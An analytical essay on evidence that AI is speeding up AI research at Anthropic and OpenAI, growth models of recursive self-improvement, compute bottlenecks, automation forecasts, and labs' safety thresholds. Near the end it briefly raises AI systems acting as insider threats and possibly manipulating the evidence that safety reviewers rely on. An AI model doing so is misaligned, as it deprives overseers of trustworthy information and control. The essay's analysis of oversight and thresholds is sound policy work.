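Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the evidence it saw. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about fifteen interviews, which excluded especially sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

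Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, are central to the findings. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express. They rule out the view that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace, which Zvi says someone could still argue from the released models alone. They also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

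| What METR estimated | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment for October 2026, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

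Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making roughly two years of progress in one. The lower figure of 1.4 seriously challenges that result. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall judgment compares the present rate with that of March 2024 to October 2025. That judgment also rests on evidence that METR could not publish, and members of the team disagreed about the judgment.

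METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing and contributing to progress before October 2025, so it would have had to start growing much faster to explain a doubling. METR could check this against Anthropic's records for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This conclusion does not cover compute for experiments. A lab that gives its researchers more of it may find better algorithms sooner, even without AI.

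METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR says other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons, as Cotra notes, and the public evidence for AI's share is mostly indirect. Growth in training compute does not explain the change, AI use has risen steeply, and the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. The interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

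METR also found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because AECI favors tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because METR gives too little weight to causes other than AI. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, continuing automation may add to the speedup, and AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

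The redactions have drawn the most criticism. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but it acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions and wants Congress to obtain the full report. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, however, that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

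Both positions on publication are reasonable, but a third option is to let a few more evaluators or government officials read the full report and say whether they agree with it. METR's conclusion would then no longer depend on one team's reading.

There is also a dispute over Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic chose its public wording because it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR nevertheless concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic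 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because a factor of two also appears in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

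The result surprised many specialists, including METR's own team. They had expected that a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. The assessment is strong evidence that Anthropic has sped up, because the people who found the acceleration in the company's data had wide access and no prior leaning toward that answer. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, at least for readers who have only the public version.

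### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' *loss* in pretraining, which does not depend on benchmarks. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token (a short piece of text) that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

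In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the loss (which can also be expressed as perplexity) of successive models on a sample of the company's code withheld from their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki argues that loss will stay informative when today's benchmarks are obsolete, because OpenAI has tracked it through every generation of its models.

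*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, November 24, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, since loss leaves out what models learn after pretraining, including reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly moved. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The factor of seven therefore compares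 a year in which loss fell quickly with years in which OpenAI made most of its progress by other means.

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new, longer tokens are harder to predict and OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates the earlier improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Zvi doubts this but, because the test sample is small, does not rule it out. Loss also has an unknown floor above zero, because nobody could predict every token of a program. Near that floor, loss would fall more slowly even if the models kept improving just as fast.

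In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks Cotra, Denain and Cunningham should have considered a simpler explanation for the break than AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of human ideas and then quickly scaled up with compute it already had.

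OpenAI's explanation is close to this. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This is almost the reverse of METR's guess for Anthropic. They may both be correct, since they concern different companies and different measures. But if Pachocki is right, the OpenAI record is poor evidence that AI had already sped up research by the start of 2026. Later models will be a better test. If OpenAI was mainly using up a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If the loss keeps falling steeply without faster growth in compute, that would suggest AI is now finding the improvements.

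## Estimating how far the acceleration could run

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, that pace could keep rising, settle at the new level or fall back. Better AI adds research labor, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Most estimates for AI research start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which describes how these two effects shape growth in a whole economy.

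### The growth model

Let *S* be a lab's algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start. In Jones's model it grows according to

*S*′ = *R* · *S*^(1−*β*)

where *S*′ is the increase in *S* per year, *R* is research output and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the proportional growth rate, *S*′/*S* = *R* · *S*^(−*β*). With *β* = 0.5, a lab that has already made its algorithms 100 times as efficient needs ten times its original research output to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

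Suppose research output, *R*, is proportional to labor raised to the power *α*, the return to research labor. *α* is usually below 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With *α* = 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its output.

Once AI does all the research, the researchers are agents running on the lab's chips. If the number of chips stays fixed and the algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many agents of the same ability. (This assumes that running models gets more efficient at the same rate as training them.) Labor is then proportional to *S*, research output is proportional to *S*^*α*, and

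*S*′/*S* ∝ *S*^*α* · *S*^(−*β*) = *S*^(*α*−*β*)

If *α* exceeds *β*, each gain in efficiency adds more research output than the next gain requires, so growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth stays steady. If *α* is smaller, growth slows, although *S* keeps rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves a gap in Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion. Progress can fade even at a lab that has automated everything if ideas run out quickly enough.

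Take a lab whose efficiency is growing threefold a year when AI takes over. Its starting growth rate is *g* = ln 3, or about 1.10. Solving the equation gives *S* = (1 − (*α* − *β*)*gt*)^(−1/(*α*−*β*)) after *t* years:

| Time since full automation | *α* − *β* = 0.2 | *α* = *β* | *α* − *β* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 years | 217 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 years | 38,000 | 81 | 23 |
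| 5 years | Infinite since about year 4.6 | 243 | 41 |

With *α* − *β* = 0.2, the expression in brackets reaches zero after 1/(0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 4.6 years, and *S* diverges. With *α* − *β* = −0.2, efficiency is 41 times higher after five years, compared with 243 times at a steady rate. By then it is growing only about 1.7-fold a year.

The three paths are hard to tell apart in the first year. After twelve months, the growth rate has risen by 28 percent in the accelerating case and fallen by 18 percent in the fading case. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's measurement at Anthropic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly concludes that a lab can enter the self-amplifying regime before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. A lab that started at ninefold growth a year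 would follow a path of the same shape, but twice as quickly.

No real lab's progress would become infinite. Between the fourth year and the middle of the fifth, the accelerating column rises more than 100,000-fold, while a lab would have time for two three-month training runs. Efficiency also has a ceiling, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. *α* and *β* may also change as research grows far beyond the range of the historical data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a growth spurt that sustains itself for a while and then stops. Davidson and Houlden (2025) build such limits into their simulation of software progress after full automation, but they have to assume how far software is from its limits, how much extra parallel labor helps and how large the first jump in speed would be. The divergence in the simple equation is best read to mean that growth would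 keep speeding up until something outside the equation stopped it.

### What past progress implies

Researchers usually report the ratio *r* = *α*/*β*, called the *returns to research effort*. Growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. They can estimate *r* from periods of steady growth, when research output rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. *α* times the growth rate of research labor then equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency, so *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labor.

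*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of *r*. Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden's central figure is 1.2, and Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. Most central estimates are above 1, but several ranges extend well below it (Davidson and Houlden's runs from 0.4 to 3.6). All the estimates come from years when people did the research.

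Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. In the worked example above, the same rise takes 4.1 years. The ratio *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but the timing also depends on the starting rate and the size of *α* − *β*.

Tadepalli thinks the standard model misses something important by treating research labor as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the output that AI gets from a unit of compute on those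 tasks.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional workers.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at frontier labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how working time divides between METR's short and long test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the work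 people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it describes the spread of the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. More robust findings are that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and that knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

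That growth rate is poorly known. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If all of that came from better algorithms, *r* would be ln 13/0.86, or about 3. But prices also fall because chips improve and sellers accept smaller margins, so 3 is too high. One of Tadepalli's four sources excludes the effect of better hardware and estimates about 3.2-fold a year, or an *r* of 1.4. Frontier labs could use their own records to narrow this range.

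Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, before full automation. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though that figure is rising.

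They published this in September 2026. Anthropic's staff have since reported gains about twice as large with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5. By the same method, a doubling would pass the threshold if the models had improved by less than about five points in between, because 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. METR considers such self-reports very weak evidence, so they don't establish that the loop now sustains itself, but they do make the September conclusion hard to rely on.

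### Whether compute would stop it

The simple growth model puts no limit on how much a lab can gain from extra labor. But if the number of chips is fixed, millions of agents might spend most of their time waiting for experiment results.

Economists describe this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. With equal weights on labor *L* and compute *K*, both set to 1 today, the pace of progress is

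*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The parameter *ρ* measures how well one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace grows with the square root of labor. If *ρ* is negative, labor and compute are poor substitutes. As labor grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero, and with *K* = 1 the pace approaches (½)^(1/*ρ*), or 2^(−1/*ρ*). For *ρ* = −0.5 that is 2², so even infinitely many AI researchers could make progress only four times as fast.

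| *ρ* | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The choice of *ρ* makes little difference at first. With ten times the labor, which is roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic today, the last three rows are between 2.3 and 3.2. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from current data.

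Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue for a low ceiling in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that labor and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*), so values below 1 imply a ceiling, and 0.7 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.43 and a limit of about fivefold. If AI research were similar, they argue, a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Their earlier work had found an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Because they think experiments matter too, they conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default.

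Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but they offer two other kinds of evidence. Among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, which suggests that compute drove much of the progress. They also observed that decades of automating the programming and laboratory work in research had not dramatically accelerated it. METR's finding at Anthropic now counts against this second argument, at least for AI research.

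Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to such an explosion but doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. Studies of factories typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Long-run estimates of *ρ* are closer to zero because firms have time to reorganize around whatever they have in abundance, and fast-thinking agents might reorganize a lab in days.

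Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausible. A lab with unlimited brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop them as soon as the answer was clear and improve every layer of its software. Davidson thinks this would speed up progress more than tenfold, and puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. A commenter on Davidson's essay adds that if labor and compute were poor substitutes, adding compute without labor would also have stopped helping, yet compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012 and labor perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

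The next disagreement is about what researchers run short of. Davidson argues that they need experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so both inputs grow together. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and a lab can't run more of those if it also uses every efficiency gain to improve its frontier model. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though labs could run fewer and fewer such experiments because their largest training runs grew faster than their supply of compute.

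Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and if labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough to rule out a ceiling. They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Because frontier models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

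Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab, in every year, spent one-third as much compute on research as on training. They took that ratio from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this assumption amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

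The answer changes the condition for an explosion. If labor and compute substitute easily, *r* has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. With a Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights, labor contributes only half of the return to research, so *r* has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates above. If labor and compute are poor substitutes, progress can keep accelerating only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. But if experiments also need less compute as *S* grows, both inputs grow with *S*, and the threshold goes back to 1.

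Much of the debate therefore depends on whether the experiments that lead to the next improvement have to get larger as frontier models do. Chan and colleagues leave this open, but they point out that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and that AI researchers could work on improving this extrapolation. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

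### Training time, data and chips

A lab can't use a better model before it has trained it. If each training run takes three months, the lab gets at most four new generations a year, however many agents it has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* identifies the length of the development cycle as the limit on amplification once a lab has abundant research labor. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. A lab can keep improving one model with further post-training, and it can use more efficient training to reach the same capability in a shorter run. They found no direct evidence on how much either would help. Some gains, such as software that runs existing models more cheaply, need no new training run.

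Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. Labs have avoided this problem in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. This method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change some code and measure the effect, but not biology or other fields that depend on slow or expensive measurements. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are extraordinarily good at AI research but only moderately better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues treat acceleration in narrow but not broad capabilities as a separate case.

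Chips limit the number of agents, but that limit is already high. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The labs now employ thousands. More chips would allow more agents, but factories and power plants take years to build, so most of these models hold compute fixed. Over a longer period, that assumption understates the available compute, because revenue from useful AI pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower loop, but note that shortages of power and capital could restrict it.

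Labs also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single lab is. An estimate for one lab could then be too low for the industry.

### Forecasts of full automation

Everything above describes what happens once AI does all or nearly all of the research. Forecasts of when that will happen differ by years, largely because forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

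METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, February 2026) adds partial automation to the growth model. AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies effective labor by 1/(1 − *f*). As models improve, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Kwa wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model and used 8 parameters instead of its 33. In the AI Futures Model, changing one uncertain parameter can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

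Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, and by 2035 most simulations have research output at 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Growth in compute, which Kwa sets at 2.6-fold a year until 2029, contributes more to this increase than automation does. Kwa's range for *α* is about 0.1 to 0.35. In the middle of that range, at about 0.21, 99 percent automation multiplies labor by 100 but research output by only 2.6. With *α* in that range and *β* between 0.3 and 1, growth would nearly always slow down if compute were fixed, even after full automation, so the increase doesn't come from a self-sustaining explosion.

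The model's starting point is out of date. Kwa assumed that AI was multiplying research labor by 1.33 to 2 in January 2026. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in the fall is about ten, which in Kwa's formula means that *f* has reached 0.9. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the model would have taken about three years, until early 2029, to reach that value. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, but *f* is much higher because the formula assumes that a speedup can come only from fully automated tasks. Anyone who uses the model now should start it from a later point on the curve, which would bring the 2032 date forward.

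Greenblatt's forecast of a speedup of at most 1.3 times in 2026 also proved too cautious. Both forecasts underestimated how much AI would help researchers before it could replace them.

In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a probability of at least 60 percent that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. In *Automating AI Research*, he bases this estimate on public tests. In one, agents must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 22 percent in September 2024 to 96 percent in December 2025. METR's time horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Results were weaker when agents had to post-train a small model themselves. The best scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions that human experts produced.

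Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas but, like Anthropic, argued that most progress does not need them. Clark also saw very preliminary signs of creativity. For example, one model attempted about 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, one of them mildly interesting. Such signs are much stronger now that newer models regularly solve open problems in mathematics. It is less clear that these models have become better at choosing research questions, where success is much harder to check. The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues is still the main evidence against Clark's date. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, arrive at a similar date by extending recent trends, which tentatively suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

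For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would come next, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the labs. Lab researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. The interviews are a poor guide to current opinion, because they took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

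The fastest and most recent forecast is from Cotra, who wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up researchers further, which would bring still better models sooner. But Cotra also notes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation. The pace can keep rising only if AI's help grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

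A single year of doubled progress can't show whether that is happening. The pace at Anthropic would look much the same whether *α* was above or below *β*. Compute and staff are also still growing, which can hide a fading loop for years. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The published forecasts therefore give labs and governments a range of 2027 to the mid-2030s to plan for, and the early dates deserve more weight than they did in February.

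## Setting thresholds and having outsiders check them

A lab can't tell from one year of faster progress whether the acceleration will fade or compound, but it can decide in advance what it will do in either case. A *threshold* is a level of capability or acceleration at which a lab has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For a threshold to be usable, the lab has to state what it measures, what level counts, who decides whether it has reached that level, which safeguards it will apply and by when. If a lab promises to tighten security once AI makes its research "much faster", but doesn't say faster than when, by how much or how soon it will act, nobody can show that it has broken the promise.

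### What three companies have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI R&D into their safety policies. The table covers the July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | Operative words | What follows |
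|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost | Logging of all critical development work, security projects, alignment assessments, outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | "Observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
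| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | Tighter security and a review of the safety case, including before large internal deployments |
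| Google DeepMind, automation | Models can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI", at comparable cost | The same, with a higher level of security |

Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A lab at double the rate would make two years of such gains, or 81-fold, in a single year. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which would speed up progress by less.

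The same lab could meet one policy's threshold but not another's. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is right at Anthropic's own threshold. It would probably count as substantial under Google DeepMind's wording, which gives no number, and it is far below OpenAI's fivefold standard. That standard also takes a long time to confirm. OpenAI's example is a model generation finished in about four weeks, so a lab that waited three months to see whether the pace would last would have built about three new generations by then. The clause about a superhuman research agent is meant to give an earlier warning.

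OpenAI's High level is much closer. In the OpenAI poll described earlier, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The poll question closely follows the threshold's wording, so the result suggests that OpenAI has reached the High level, although the preferences of 28 people do not measure a model's effect on research.

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway.

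Anthropic's policy also sets no deadline for the safeguards that follow, only for reporting. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats from insiders, including AI systems. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. The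 developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's earlier policy promised more: the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. But without the pledge, outsiders can no longer predict what Anthropic will do when it reaches its threshold. Its firmest remaining commitment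 is that if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety.

### Anthropic and its own line

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was below the threshold, and by November it said that it had met it. The August risk report covered the models the company had on July 15 and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the report attributed most of the speedup in 2025 to causes other than AI but called Anthropic's models "a key factor" in the faster trends since then.

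Brinsa recounts that METR, which had read the private version with its figure of 1.97, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the line in July, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Crossing the line is a warning about where development is heading, and a lab's models at that point may still be fairly safe.

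In the first version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. The amended prospectus also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its assessment on November 5, and a day later Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She applied the policy's test to METR's findings. The test requires only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's guess of 80 percent easily satisfies it.

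Her argument is weaker on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace in the preceding period, but the policy also requires a doubling of the *fastest* pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. METR had warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company had once sustained a pace 20 percent faster than in the comparison period, an acceleration of 1.9 times would count as only about 1.6 times under the policy. The records needed to check this are not public.

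On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that said the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, a second amendment to the prospectus said the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected doublings as well as observed ones. Zinner defends this rule, arguing that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a lab that waits for the trend will decide too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name any future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.

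Anthropic and Cotra came to the same conclusion within four days of each other, but Cotra relied on acceleration that METR had already observed, while Anthropic relied on acceleration that it expected.

The determination also exposed a gap in the policy, because acceleration is a property of the whole company but some of the safeguards depend on particular models. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether that rule applies if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic's separate list of plans for the threshold does include outside review. The company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

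### Acting on an estimate of 1.9

METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. We can roughly estimate the probability that the true value is above the threshold of 2 by assuming that its logarithm is normally distributed. On a log scale, the interval runs from ln 1.5 = 0.41 to ln 2.8 = 1.03. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.16. The threshold is ln(2/1.9) = 0.05 above the estimate, or about a third of a standard deviation, which gives a 37 percent chance that the true value is above 2.

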